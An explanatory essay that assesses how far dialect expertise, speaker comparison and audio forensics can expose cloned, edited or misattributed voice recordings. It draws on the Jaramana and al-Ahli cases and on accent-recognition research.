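# Can dialect expertise reliably expose cloned voices in propaganda?

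## What can be false about a voice recording, and who checks it?

Recordings of politicians, clerics and fighters circulate as propaganda in wars and election campaigns. When the supposed speaker denies the words, journalists and investigators often ask people who know his dialect, the regional or social variety of a language that he speaks, whether the voice is his. They must now also consider voice clones, which are synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) report in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* that some cloning systems need only a few seconds of that person's speech.

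### The Jaramana recording

Late on Saturday 26 April 2025, an anonymous audio clip of a man insulting the Prophet Muhammad went viral in Syria. Social media users named the speaker as Marwan Kiwan, a cleric of the Druze, a religious minority that makes up about 3% of Syria's population. Kiwan posted a video denying that he had made the recording and calling whoever had an evil man who wanted to set Syrians against each other. By early Tuesday, Druze gunmen and pro-government fighters were battling in Jaramana, a mostly Druze and Christian suburb of Damascus (Sanadiki, 2025, *At least 10 killed in Syria after clashes sparked by audio clip*, Associated Press).

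The interior ministry announced a preliminary finding almost at once, but news outlets reported it with different meanings. Sanadiki reported that the ministry's first inquiries showed that Kiwan was not responsible. Rudaw (2025), a Kurdish news outlet, quoted the ministry as saying that its findings "do not conclusively link" him to the clip. This more cautious wording leaves open the possibility that he did speak and that investigators could not yet show it.

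The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a war monitor based in Britain, counted at least 10 dead on 29 April and 18 a day later. The fighting then spread to the nearby town of Sahnaya and the mainly Druze southern province of Suwayda, and by 3 May local authorities reported more than 80 deaths, according to DW's *Latest deadly violence in Syria* (2025). Later totals for the whole episode are higher. Alahmad, in *‘You’re a Druze… We Will Burn You and Your Motorcycle’*, an investigation for the group Syrians for Truth and Justice, gives at least 119. The EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, gives a reported figure of 134: 88 Druze fighters, 14 civilians and 32 members of government and allied forces. The clip was not the only cause of the violence. Druze militiamen and government forces had already fought in Jaramana at the end of February, and a senior Druze source told Rudaw that the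 attackers were using the audio as a pretext.

Almost a year later, the UN's commission of inquiry on Syria sided with the cleric, describing the recording as "wrongly attributed to a Druze Sheikh" in its March 2026 report, the UN Human Rights Council's *International Human Rights Law and International Humanitarian Law violations committed*. Alahmad also treats the point as confirmed, but doesn't name who confirmed it. But nobody has publicly established how the recording was made. Kiwan himself called it "fabricated", according to The New Arab's *Deadly clashes in Syria's Jaramana after audio recording insulting Prophet Muhammad circulates*, and that word could equally describe a machine-made voice, a hired actor or skilful editing.

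### Four explanations for a disputed clip

A clip like this one may be a voice clone, a recording of someone else, an edited recording of real speech, or what its publisher says it is.

There are two main ways to clone a voice. Text-to-speech software turns written text into speech in the target's voice, while voice conversion software changes a recording of a real speaker so that it sounds like the target. In the best-known political example, a robocall in January 2024 used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to urge Democrats not to vote in a presidential primary. We know the voice was cloned because the political consultant who paid for the call admitted it, and he was fined $6 million. Without an admission, the verdict is usually less certain. In March 2025, a clip circulated in which US Vice President JD Vance seemed to complain about Elon Musk. Journalists at DW's *Fact check* called it "likely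 fake" and described a poor-quality recording with a lot of noise and noticeable pauses.

A clip can also contain real speech by someone other than the person named. It may be a stranger's recording circulated under a famous name, or a deliberate imitation. Neither involves software, so there are no traces of synthesis for a detection tool to find. The Syrian ministry seems to have assumed that another person was speaking, since it kept searching for the man behind the voice. The UN commission's phrase is consistent with this but does not prove it, because a clone of Kiwan's voice would also be wrongly attributed to him.

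Editing is harder to recognize as fakery because every sound in an edited recording can be authentic. An editor can cut out a "not", join two answers from different parts of an interview, or remove the question that gave a sentence its meaning. Jeremy Moss, a Michigan state senator running for Congress, raised this possibility about a 25-second clip that spread in the summer of 2026. In it, a speaker says that the whole purpose of his campaign is to secure American support for Israel. Moss called the clip "either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication", as Goodwin (2026) reported in *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* for *The Washington Post*. False labels can also mislead listeners without changing the sound. One political group posted the clip with captions in which the speaker says Israel uses the United States as a "pawn", but that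 remark is not audible in the recording.

Someone may also falsely deny that a genuine recording is real. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can more easily dismiss an awkward recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend." Goodwin describes Congressman Randy Fine, whose office confirmed that he was the man going through a voter's mailbox in a surveillance video. Fine later suggested that it might have been an AI video.

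More than one of these explanations can apply to the same recording. A forger who has an hour of real speech and needs one damning sentence may clone only that sentence and splice it in. Most of the recording will then pass any test of whose voice it is.

### Who can answer what

No single specialist covers all four. The specialists a newsroom or court can call on work on three different questions: where a speaker comes from, whether two recordings are of the same speaker, and whether a recording is authentic.

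Linguists who know a region's dialects check where a speaker comes from. Governments use this expertise in asylum cases, where it is called language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO). The analyst listens for features that people from one place share and people from another lack. For instance, many Americans pronounce *cot* and *caught* alike, while others use different vowels. Linguists call the loss of this difference the low-back merger, and Sun and colleagues cite it as a contrast that is still noticeable and measurable in Midwestern English. The merger is a feature of accent, the pronunciation part of a dialect, whereas the choice between *pop* and *soda* is a matter of vocabulary, which belongs to dialect but not to accent. A written transcript shows which word a speaker chose but not how he pronounced his vowels, and a 25-second clip may not contain a word like *caught*.

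Forensic phoneticians and operators of automatic speaker recognition systems check the speaker's identity. The phoneticians compare the disputed recording with recordings of a known person, by ear and by acoustic measurement. This work is called forensic speaker comparison, and it requires an undisputed recording of the suspect. In the Jaramana case, unnamed informed sources told reporters that the ministry was matching the voice against known databases, which is speaker comparison, according to The Media Line's *Syria Probes Viral Blasphemous Audio as Sectarian Unrest Turns Deadly* (2025). A match could have given the police a name, but it would not have shown whether anyone had cut the recording or generated it.

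Audio forensic examiners authenticate a recording by testing whether it is what its source says it is. They look at the file's metadata, search for cuts, and run detectors that software developers have trained on real and synthetic speech. In December 2025, after a fatal shooting in Durian Tunggal, Malaysian police sent a recording to the national cybersecurity agency for verification and took voice samples for comparison from the victims' relatives, the complainant and the police officers involved in the operation (Bernama, *AUDIO RECORDING FROM DURIAN TUNGGAL SHOOTING SENT TO CYBERSECURITY MALAYSIA*, 2025).

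The checks on the Moss clip addressed its authenticity but did not establish that the speaker was Moss. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher and chief science officer of the detection company GetReal Security, ran the clip through the company's detector and found no evidence of AI generation. It did not sound spliced to him, and the metadata suggested an iPhone recording. Henk van Ess, an investigator who specialises in AI-generated content, ran it through a commercial detector called Hive, which did not flag it, and the voice technology firm ElevenLabs said that the clip did not come from its tool. Neither man compared the voice with known recordings of Moss, so the results are just as compatible with an iPhone recording of somebody else. It also remained unknown who made the recording and what the speaker said before and after the excerpt.

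A match in dialect or voice does not show that a recording is genuine. Suppose a dialect expert had concluded that the speaker in the Jaramana clip grew up in Suwayda, the province of about 400,000 people that some of the early posts pointed to. That finding would have been consistent with the accusation against any man from the province, and also with a clone that reproduces the local dialect. A match in speaker comparison narrows the field much further, but a cloner is trying to produce that resemblance. In one set of listening tests that Sun and colleagues summarise, participants judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time, but they were right only about 60% of the time about whether a voice was AI-generated. A witness who says that a recording sounds like a particular man may mistakenly believe he has also shown that it is a recording of him.

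### Measuring who gets it right

The weight an expert's answer deserves depends on how often such answers are wrong. Researchers use a few standard measures for this, which can be defined with an invented test. In the test, a listener hears 100 fake clips and 100 genuine ones in random order and labels each as fake or genuine.

| | She answers "fake" | She answers "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake clips | 60 | 40 |
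| 100 genuine clips | 10 | 90 |

Her hit rate is the share of fakes she calls fake, here 60%. Her false alarm rate is the share of genuine clips she calls fake, here 10%. She is right about 150 of 200 clips, or 75%.

A more suspicious man taking the same test might call 90 of the 100 fakes fake, but also 40 of the 100 genuine clips, so he too would be right 150 times. On a test that contained only fakes, he would score 90% and the woman 60%, because he says "fake" more readily. But he is no better than she is at telling the two kinds of clip apart.

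For this reason psychologists split performance into sensitivity, the ability to tell real from synthetic speech, and response bias, the habit of favouring one answer whatever is playing. The usual index of sensitivity is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It turns 50% into 0, 60% into 0.25 and 90% into 1.28; proportions below half become negative, so 10% becomes −1.28. The woman scores 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, and the man also scores 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. Someone who guesses scores zero. A common index of response bias, c, is minus half the sum of the two z values. It is about +0.51 for her, a lean towards "genuine", and −0.51 for him, an equal lean towards "fake". A study that reports only how many fakes its listeners caught therefore doesn't show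 whether they can tell fakes from genuine recordings or just tend to call recordings fake.

Automatic detectors usually produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a clip counts as fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech. Engineers therefore compare detectors by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine clips flagged. If a detector had the woman's error rates at a strict threshold and the man's at a lax one, its equal error rate would be about 22%, at a threshold between those two (assuming that the scores of real and fake clips follow bell curves of equal width). A lower rate is better, and 50% is no better than chance. The rate is measured on the test clips, and someone who uses the detector on a new recording has to choose a threshold without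 knowing whether the recording is fake.

A verification team needs a measure that applies to a single recording. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Here the evidence is a listener's answer. The woman in the test says "fake" for 60% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips, so her "fake" has a likelihood ratio of 60/10, or 6, in favour of a fake. The suspicious man says "fake" for 90% of fakes and 40% of genuine clips, so his ratio is only 90/40, or 2.25. But his "genuine" is stronger evidence than hers, because he gives that answer for 60% of genuine clips and only 10% of fakes.

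A likelihood ratio of 6 means the odds are six to one that the clip is fake only if fakes and genuine clips were equally common to begin with. Suppose 1,000 disputed recordings reach a newsroom and 50 of them are fake. The woman will flag 30 of the 50 fakes and 95 of the 950 genuine clips, so 24% of her 125 alarms will be right. If half of the 1,000 were fake and she were just as accurate, 86% of her alarms would be right.

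The ratio also depends on which two explanations the expert compares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very close match between a disputed clip and a cleric's sermons turns up in 80 of 100 comparisons when the cleric is the speaker, in 1 of 100 when the speaker is another man from his province, and in 60 of 100 when the clip is a clone of the cleric's voice. The match then favours the cleric over the other man by 80 to 1, but over a clone by only 80 to 60, which is very weak evidence. An expert who has considered only the other man can truthfully report very strong support for the cleric's voice, but an editor worried about a clone would learn almost nothing from that report.

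## What does a wrong dialect prove about a recording?

People who reject a recording because of its dialect usually say only that the supposed speaker doesn't talk like that, but the full argument has three premises.

1. The named speaker uses dialect D.
2. The voice in the recording departs from D.
3. The named speaker would not depart from D in this way.

The conclusion is that someone or something else is speaking.

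Even if all three premises are true, the argument can fail when a recording has been edited. An editor who cuts a few words or joins halves of two sentences may produce grammar that no native speaker would use, although the right man spoke every word. If nobody has edited the recording, the conclusion does follow from the premises, but the premises are hard to establish.

### Testing the premises

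Many Druze from Suwayda, for example, pronounce the Arabic letter qaf as a *q* made far back in the mouth. Most people in Damascus replace it with a glottal stop, the catch in the middle of "uh-oh". In a hypothetical recording attributed to a Druze cleric from Suwayda, the speaker uses glottal stops throughout.

An expert needs to know more than the cleric's birthplace to say that he speaks the Suwayda dialect. He may have gone to school in Damascus, or had a Damascene mother and used both pronunciations since childhood. People who move as adults also pick up features of the new place's dialect, often unevenly, so a man's vocabulary may change while his vowels stay the same. Some places have no single local dialect. Most people in Gaza are refugees from the 1948 war or their descendants, and their families came from towns and villages that did not all share a dialect.

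Recordings of the cleric himself are better evidence, but there may be few of them, or they may include little of his everyday speech. Clerics mostly appear in public to preach, and they preach largely in formal Arabic, in which everyone is supposed to pronounce qaf as *q*. Twenty hours of sermons may therefore reveal very little about how he pronounces it in conversation.

Poor sound can make a speaker's dialect seem wrong when it isn't. Traditional telephone networks carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Much of the energy that distinguishes *s* from *f* lies above that range, and the lower limit distorts acoustic measurements of some vowels. A glottal stop is little more than a very short silence, so a momentary dropout can sound like one. A bad line obscures vocabulary and word order much less than vowels, but anyone who judges them from translated subtitles is partly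 judging the translator's choices.

The claim that the cleric *would not* speak this way is usually the hardest to support. Speakers change style with the occasion. They also shift towards the speech of the person they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. The cleric might use glottal stops on the phone to an official in Damascus and return to *q* when his brother calls. He might also be quoting or mocking a Damascene, and a 20-second clip might contain only the quotation. A Damascene will likewise pronounce every *q* when reciting scripture.

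Some dialect mismatches are stronger evidence of cloning than others. A shift towards the speech of the capital is weak evidence, because almost everyone hears that variety and many people can speak it. A grammatical form from a region where the cleric has never lived is stronger evidence, particularly if it recurs, is clear despite the poor sound and replaces a form he uses in comparable conversations. If an expert reports only that the dialect is "wrong", an editor can't tell which kind of mismatch the expert found.

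### A stranger, an actor or a clone

Even a well-supported mismatch shows only that the named man did not produce the speech. A dialect expert would hear the same glottal stops from a Damascene whose recording circulated under the cleric's name and from an actor who had learned the cleric's voice but not his qaf. A text-to-speech clone might also produce them if the software had learned its Arabic mainly from speakers of other dialects.

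Fact-checkers without dialect evidence can also doubt a clip but be unable to tell how it was made. Full Fact's *No evidence audio clip supposedly of Wes Streeting comments about Palestinian deaths* examines a clip in which a voice resembling that of Streeting, a British politician, swears at someone who asks about Palestinians being killed. Streeting said the clip was fake. The fact-checkers found no evidence that it was genuine, but they could not determine whether whoever made it had used artificial intelligence, edited a recording or hired an impersonator.

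A dialect mismatch and a clean result from a detector don't contradict each other, because a recording of another person would produce both.

### What one mismatch is worth

The argument is more useful when stated in terms of probabilities. The figures in this example are invented. An expert in dialect D listens to many clips and reports for each one whether she hears a mismatch.

| Origin of the clip | Mismatch | No mismatch |
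|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording of the named man | 5% | 95% |
| Text-to-speech clone | 40% | 60% |
| Clone driven by a native speaker of D | 5% | 95% |
| Another man, from a different region | 80% | 20% |

The clone driven by a native speaker is a case of voice conversion, and the example assumes that the speaker's dialect comes through intact.

A mismatch is 40/5, or 8, times more probable if the clip is a text-to-speech clone than if it is genuine. For a clone driven by a native speaker the likelihood ratio is 5/5, or 1, so the mismatch is no evidence at all. An editor who suspects cloning but has no idea which method the forger used might treat the two as equally likely. A clone would then produce a mismatch in (40% + 5%)/2 = 22.5% of cases, and the ratio is:

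22.5% / 5% = 4.5

If the editor first thought a clone and a genuine recording were equally likely, and had ruled out every other explanation, she should now put the probability of a clone at about 82%. But she can seldom rule out every other explanation. The mismatch is twice as likely if the speaker is a man from a different region as it is if the clip is a text-to-speech clone, so it is stronger evidence of a stranger than of a clone.

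If the expert hears no mismatch, the ratio of clone to genuine is:

77.5% / 95% ≈ 0.82

A correct dialect would lower an editor's estimate that a voice is cloned from 50% to about 45%, so it is almost no evidence that the recording is genuine.

The ratio of 4.5 depends heavily on the 5% mismatch rate for genuine clips, and the innocent explanations (a bad line, a shift of style, a childhood in two places) all raise that rate. If a poor phone connection led the expert to report mismatches in 15% of genuine clips and 15% of clones driven by native speakers, while the rate for text-to-speech clones stayed at 40%, the ratio would fall to about 1.8. The ratio also depends on how many cloners use a native speaker. If nine out of ten did, it would be 1.7 with the original rates. An editor therefore needs some idea of who might have made the clip, which researchers usually can't measure, as well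 as a measured rate of how often experts report mismatches in genuine speech.

### The al-Ahli call

In October 2023 listeners used dialect to challenge a recording that one side in a war had published as evidence. On the evening of 17 October an explosion killed and injured many civilians in the grounds of al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza City. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike. About three and a half hours after the explosion the Israeli military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, blamed a failed rocket fired by Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, according to JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes*.

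The next morning, Hagari read journalists a translated transcript of what he described as an intercepted call between two Hamas operatives (The Times of Israel, *IDF presents evidence misfired Gazan rocket caused hospital blast, slams Hamas ‘lies’*, 2023). The military also released the audio. The Jerusalem Post (2023) quoted the speakers as saying the fragments were "local pieces, and not Israeli shrapnel".

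That evening, Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast a sceptical report by its chief correspondent, Alex Thomson. He said Hamas called the recording an obvious fabrication, and two independent Arab journalists had told the programme the same thing "because of the language, accent, dialect, syntax and tone". In the summary transcribed in Mediaite's *Channel 4 Reporter Challenges ‘Confusing’ Gaza Blast Claims*, Thomson did not name the journalists, identify any word or vowel that sounded wrong to them, or say where they had grown up. An Arab journalist from Beirut or Cairo may be only slightly familiar with Gazan speech.

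It is unclear whether the dialect in the call was wrong at all, because two people with closer knowledge of Gaza disagreed about it in The New Arab's *Gaza Baptist Hospital massacre* (2023). Muhammad Shehada, who comes from Gaza and was then communications chief of the advocacy group Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor, said that the dialect sounded "dead foreign to Gaza itself". He considered but rejected the possibility that it came from one of Gaza's affluent areas, and added that Hamas members would not speak that way in any case. An unnamed Gazan journalist heard no significant differences between the call and Gazan speech, although he did not think it was purely the local dialect.

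Shehada offered one linguistic detail that others could check. The speakers call the armed group by its full name, *al-Jihad al-Islami*, but he said Gazans call it just *al-Jihad* or use nicknames such as *Saraya*. A poor phone line can't explain a difference in vocabulary, and a linguist could count how often Gazans use each name in other, undisputed calls. Without such a count, Shehada's claim rests on his own experience.

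His other objections depended on who the speakers were. He said that Hamas members are very religious, which shows in their tone and expressions, and that as the "most paranoid people on Earth" they would have used code words. But the Israeli military's Arabic spokesman, Avichay Adraee, described the speakers on X as a former Hamas activist and a resident of Gaza. If that was accurate, neither man had to sound like an active member. The description also made the recording harder to test because it didn't name the men, so investigators couldn't look for other recordings of them as they could for a named cleric. They had to decide how any former activist and any Gazan might talk.

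The Gazan journalist also told The New Arab that Israel has a unit specialising in varieties of Palestinian Arabic. Such a unit could presumably help to stage a convincing call, so a perfect dialect would not have proved the call genuine. But glaringly foreign speech would have been a strange mistake for the unit to make. A forger would not have needed cloning software, since two actors are enough when there are no particular voices to imitate.

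Some of the criticism was about the translation. In the Israeli English subtitles, a speaker says that "we" attribute the missile to Islamic Jihad. The New Arab's transcript, prepared with Shehada's help, has "they", as do Adraee's own Arabic subtitles. The English subtitles also turned a speaker's guess that "perhaps they shot it" from a cemetery into a plain statement. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking outlet, asked another Arabic speaker, who confirmed The New Arab's translation. The English subtitles made the call sound more like a confession than it was, but that isn't evidence that the recording was faked. The mistranslation may even be slight evidence against a fake, because a scriptwriter could have put the stronger wording in the Arabic.

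The "perhaps" also weakens the objection, made by Channel 4 and the Arab fact-checking platform Misbar, that the missile could not have come from a nearby cemetery. This objection is a problem for anyone who uses the call to locate the launch site, but a real caller who was guessing could easily be wrong.

### Two voices on two channels

On 20 October Earshot, a non-profit group that investigates audio for human rights organisations, published a technical objection to the recording. It found one speaker on the left channel and the other on the right, and concluded that someone had recorded the voices separately and combined them in audio-editing software. Earshot was suspicious because it expected an intercepted call to be a mono recording with both voices on the same channel, according to its posts as reproduced in the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria's *مذبحة مستشفى المعمداني تحقيق دولي يُكذب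 رواية إسرائيل ويثبت تورطها*.

That expectation does not hold for every interception system. ETSI's *TS 101 671* (2016) is a European technical standard for handing intercepted calls to the authorities. For each call intercepted on an ordinary circuit-switched network, it has the operator set up two delivery channels, one for the sound going to the person under surveillance and one for the sound coming from him. The standard calls this "stereo transmission". It also provides a label for a combined mono signal, so both formats exist.

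A system that follows the standard would deliver the two voices of a genuine call on separate channels, though Israel may not have used such a system to capture or store this one. Two actors with separate microphones would produce the same pattern. Separate channels alone are therefore weak evidence of fabrication until someone establishes the format of the agency's genuine intercepts.

Earshot's conclusion was more limited than many accounts of it. Soch Fact Check quotes the group as saying that its analysis "cannot categorically state that the audible dialogue is fake", though in its opinion the amount of manipulation disqualified the recording as credible evidence. In DW's *Gaza hospital blast* (2023), Tilman Wagner, a specialist in open-source investigations, similarly called the analysis "not 100% precise" but thought it at least cast doubt on the recording. Earshot's finding does not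 specifically support the dialect judgement, because two Gazans could also have recorded their lines separately.

American officials supported Israel's account of the explosion but did not vouch for this recording. They told reporters on 24 October that they had vetted an intercept of apparent Hamas affiliates and judged it authentic, according to NBC News' *U.S. intel agencies believe hospital blast caused by Palestinian rocket*. That intercept was not the recording Israel had published, and the officials could not confirm who was speaking in it. The New York Times' *U.S. Cites 'High Confidence' That Palestinian Rocket Caused Hospital Blast* (2023) describes several recordings that Israel supplied and American agencies said they had authenticated. In all of them, Hamas members gave second-hand accounts of what they believed had happened. The officials released neither audio nor transcripts,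 so outsiders could not compare these recordings with the published call.

No independent evidence has settled whether the published call is genuine, so nobody knows whether Shehada or the unnamed Gazan journalist was right. People nevertheless stated the judgement more firmly as they repeated it. By the early hours of 19 October, an X user had proposed a warning note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023), that described Channel 4's two journalists as "experts" who had found "flagrant errors". Partiet FOR, a small Norwegian political party, went further in *Faktisk.no spreads Israeli disinformation*, writing that Channel 4's independent experts had confirmed that neither speaker was a native Arabic speaker. The journalists had made no such claim in Thomson's broadcast.

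### What hit the hospital

Partiet FOR also argued that the fabrication was strong evidence of Israel's guilt, but whether the call is genuine is a separate question from what exploded at the hospital. A government can fake evidence for a true claim, and two men on a genuine call can repeat a false rumour. The recording's content fits Israel's account, but that isn't evidence that the recording is genuine. Hagari had publicly blamed Islamic Jihad before the military released it, so a forger would have known what the speakers needed to say.

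Human Rights Watch (2023) investigated the explosion without relying on the call. Its researchers examined photographs, videos and satellite images, interviewed five witnesses and consulted experts. They concluded that the cause was apparently a rocket-propelled munition of a type Palestinian armed groups commonly use, and that a large air-dropped bomb was highly unlikely. They could not visit the site or examine any remnants of the munition, and they called for further investigation into who had fired it. In preliminary work that did not depend on dialect either, Earshot and the research agency Forensic Architecture disputed Israel's account of the direction the projectile came from.

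### Dialect expertise as one check among many

Dialect knowledge can also help support a recording's authenticity. The BBC obtained six leaked phone calls that Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, appeared to have made around the time he fled the country in January 2011. Checking them took more than a year. Emir Nader, who directed the BBC's film about the calls, described the process to Haj Hamdo in *How They Did It*, an interview for the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

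Four groups of audio specialists searched for signs of editing or synthetic speech. A British forensic expert and a specialist in North African phonetics listened together for inconsistencies in the speech and unnatural sounds. The reporters also played each voice to people who knew the speaker. For Ben Ali, these included three of his senior security officials, leaders of his party and a man who did impressions of him. The team also compared what the speakers said with the historical record of those days.

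They found no reason to doubt the calls at any stage. The phonetician's contribution is hard to separate from the rest, and a correct Tunisian accent would have done little to rule out a good impersonator or a voice clone driven by a Tunisian speaker. No one on the calls confirmed that the recordings were real. Ben Ali had died in 2019, and the others denied the conversations or declined to comment.

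## How reliably can experts tell where a speaker comes from?

Experts who judge the dialect of a propaganda recording seldom find out whether they were right. Researchers know somewhat more about such judgements in asylum cases, where governments have used language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO) since the early 1990s. Officials order an analysis when an applicant has no papers or they doubt his account of where he grew up. An applicant who can prove that he comes from a country at war may be entitled to protection on that ground alone, so the analysis can matter a great deal to his claim.

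### From the interview to the conclusion

*Duly verified?* (Matras, 2018) describes how the procedure worked for 50 people who told the British authorities they were Syrian. Half spoke Arabic and half spoke Kurmanji, a variety of Kurdish. The Home Office had hired a Swedish company, Verified, to analyse their speech.

Each case began with a recorded call by phone or Skype. The interviewer, usually a Syrian who also helped to assess the recording, asked the applicant to speak as much as possible in his home language about his home town, family, schooling, local dishes and festivals, but not his reasons for seeking asylum. Most calls lasted a little over 20 minutes. The Dutch immigration service interviews applicants in person for about an hour, according to *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)* (Matras, 2025). A longer interview isn't always more useful, because questions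 about food and landmarks tend to produce single words and lists. An applicant can answer them with few tenses and no subordinate clauses, so the analysts hear little of his grammar.

Native speakers, whom the company calls analysts, next picked out features of the recording. A report typically covered five or six features of pronunciation and as many of word endings and other word forms. It covered fewer features of sentence structure and two or three vocabulary items, sometimes none. For Arabic, the list always included how the speaker pronounced the letter qaf and the vowel at the end of feminine nouns. For example, a speaker from Aleppo may say *madrase* for "school", while a speaker from Cairo says *madrasa*.

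A single feature rarely identifies a place. In his later chapter, Matras gives the example of *miš* ("not", as in "not hungry"). Egyptians, Palestinians and many North Africans say it, while Syrians and Iraqis say *mu*. If the speaker also uses a hard *g* where Palestinians use *j*, Palestine is ruled out and Egypt becomes much more likely. Two features that occur together can therefore reveal more about a speaker's origin than 20 examples of *miš*.

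Finally, a report author, whom the company calls the linguist, rated the result on a seven-point scale, from high certainty that the speech was consistent with a particular community to high certainty that it was inconsistent. The author gave one rating for the applicant's stated home in Syria and another for a rival explanation. The rival was always Cairo for Arabic speakers, and for Kurds it was the Kurmanji of northern Iraq and the neighbouring part of Turkey.

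### Linguists or native speakers?

In 2004, a group of linguists published guidelines for such reports because they were worried about the reports' quality. Under the guidelines, only qualified linguists with up-to-date expertise in the language should judge where a speaker comes from. They should support their judgement with published research and checkable examples from the recording, and express their certainty in words rather than percentages. They should also say which community the applicant probably grew up in, not the applicant's nationality, since dialects often cross borders and people pick up features from several places. Native speakers without linguistic training do not count as experts, even if they are professional interpreters.

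The Guidelines do not explicitly cover native speakers who work under a linguist's supervision. In 2009 the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics accepted that arrangement, alongside analysis by linguists with in-depth research knowledge of the language. Practice is still divided. The Dutch company De Taalstudio and the Swiss government's unit, LINGUA, rely mainly on specialist linguists. The Swedish companies Verified and Sprakab use supervised native speakers, as does the Dutch immigration service. At the two Swedish companies, the supervising linguist often doesn't know the language.

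Fraser (2009), in *The role of 'educated native speakers' in providing language analysis*, reviewed earlier research on how well linguists and other people recognise accents. She accepted language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO) as a valid aid to asylum decisions. But she found no conditions under which ordinary listeners had approached the accuracy needed for forensic work, and she called for proper tests and independent accreditation of the agencies that carry out LADO.

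Tina Cambier-Langeveld, who defended the Dutch service's method, thought the greater danger was a linguist working alone in a language he had not grown up with. Because the service tests, trains and supervises its analysts, Cambier-Langeveld (2011) wanted people to call them "expert native speakers". Fraser replied the same year that the Guidelines had never been meant to exclude native speakers. She objected to relying on their impressions without a trained linguist, particularly when outsiders could not check those impressions.

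Those impressions can be very vague. Matras quotes one of Verified's Arabic consultants, who was sure that an applicant was "pure Egyptian" because of his "melody dialect accent and way of speech". The two journalists who rejected the al-Ahli call on Channel 4 gave similar reasons. Such judgments may be right, but other people can't check them if the listener can't describe what he heard.

Fraser's review, as the phonetician Sylvia Moosmüller pointed out, showed that ordinary listeners make mistakes but not that linguists make fewer. Foulkes, French and Wilson (2019), in *LADO as forensic speaker profiling*, argue that linguists and ordinary listeners know different things and should work together. Their main example is a tape that West Yorkshire Police received in the 1970s from a man who talked about a series of murders. The dialectologist Stanley Ellis placed the accent in Sunderland,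 partly because the man often dropped his *h*'s, as people do south of Newcastle but not in the city itself. No published description distinguished one Sunderland neighbourhood from the next, so Ellis played the tape to local people, weighed their reactions and settled on the northern suburbs. When police arrested the speaker in 2005, he was living within two miles of the area Ellis had identified.

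A case from 2005 was more difficult. British officials wanted to know the origin of a man who had lived for years as "Lord Buckingham" under a dead child's identity. Foulkes and colleagues ruled out Australia and South Africa fairly easily, but found it much harder to decide where he did come from, even though English is the best documented language in the world and they consulted seven other specialists. He spoke mostly like someone from south-eastern England, but he sometimes pronounced the *r* in words like *car*, and he said *news* as "nooze". A Canadian linguist leaned towards a non-standard British dialect. Most of the team favoured the United States, and days later a sister in Florida recognised his photograph.

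Forensic scientists call testing a stated origin "verification" and the harder task of identifying an origin when the possible answers are open "classification". These stories show that a team can succeed at both, but not how often, because experts are more likely to publish the cases they got right.

### Accent tests with known answers

Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers know where every speaker comes from. In 2009 Kim Wilson tested who could recognise Ghanaian English, in work that she and Paul Foulkes later summarised. She compared native speakers, academic and postgraduate linguists, linguistics undergraduates, and people who did LADO professionally. The native speakers did best, and considerably better than some of the professionals. But the linguists were not Ghanaian and had learned about the accent mainly from notes that Wilson gave them. The experiment therefore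 showed that growing up with an accent helps people recognise it, but did not show whether linguistic training also helps native speakers.

Muhammad-Gombe, French and Chodroff, in *A Comparative Analysis of Nigerian Linguistically-Naïve Native Speakers*, designed a study to separate the two. They recruited 80 people without linguistic training, mostly students and administrative staff at Nigerian universities, and 25 academic linguists. All were native speakers of Hausa, Igbo, Kanuri or Yoruba. Each listener heard 18 clips, about 30 seconds long, of people speaking English, partly reading a set text and partly talking about their lives. Four clips came from speakers of each of the four languages, and the other two came from a Ghanaian and a Guinean. The listeners had to name the speaker's first language or answer "non-Nigerian", so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

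| Speaker in the clip | Correct answers, non-linguists | Correct answers, linguists |
|---|---|---|
| Same first language as the listener | 77% | 76% |
| Another of the four Nigerian languages | 45% | 52% |
| Ghanaian or Guinean | 21% | 28% |
| All clips | 49% | 55% |

The linguists' small overall advantage was not statistically significant. Sharing the speaker's first language made a far bigger difference. The five linguists who specialised in speech sounds scored 75% on accents of their own language, no better than their colleagues.

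This is weaker evidence that training is useless than it may appear, because a study with only 25 linguists could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The tie in the first row also depends on the five Kanuri linguists, who recognised Kanuri speakers only 7 times out of 20. The Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba linguists together got 86% right with their own accents, compared with 77% for the corresponding non-linguists. Excluding the Kanuri group after seeing its score would be unjustified, but a result that depends on five people needs repeating.

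The study's non-linguist native listeners accepted 76.6% of the speakers who shared their language and wrongly accepted 14.9% of the others. An acceptance therefore had a likelihood ratio of 76.6/14.9, or about 5, in favour of a shared language. A rejection was weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 3.6 against a shared language, because the listeners rejected 85.1% of the other speakers but also 23.4% of those who shared their language.

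That second figure matters for anyone who rejects a recording because the accent sounds wrong. The earlier worked example assumed that an expert would report a dialect mismatch in 5% of genuine clips, but these native listeners misjudged nearly a quarter of genuine speakers. However, they had to pick an answer every time and might have been more careful if the researchers had let them say they were unsure.

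Some accents were much harder to identify than others. All the listeners together mistook Kanuri speakers for Hausa speakers 198 times and correctly recognised them only 151 times. They were also poor at noticing when none of the four languages fitted, identifying the Ghanaian and the Guinean as foreign in 47 of 210 attempts, little better than guessing.

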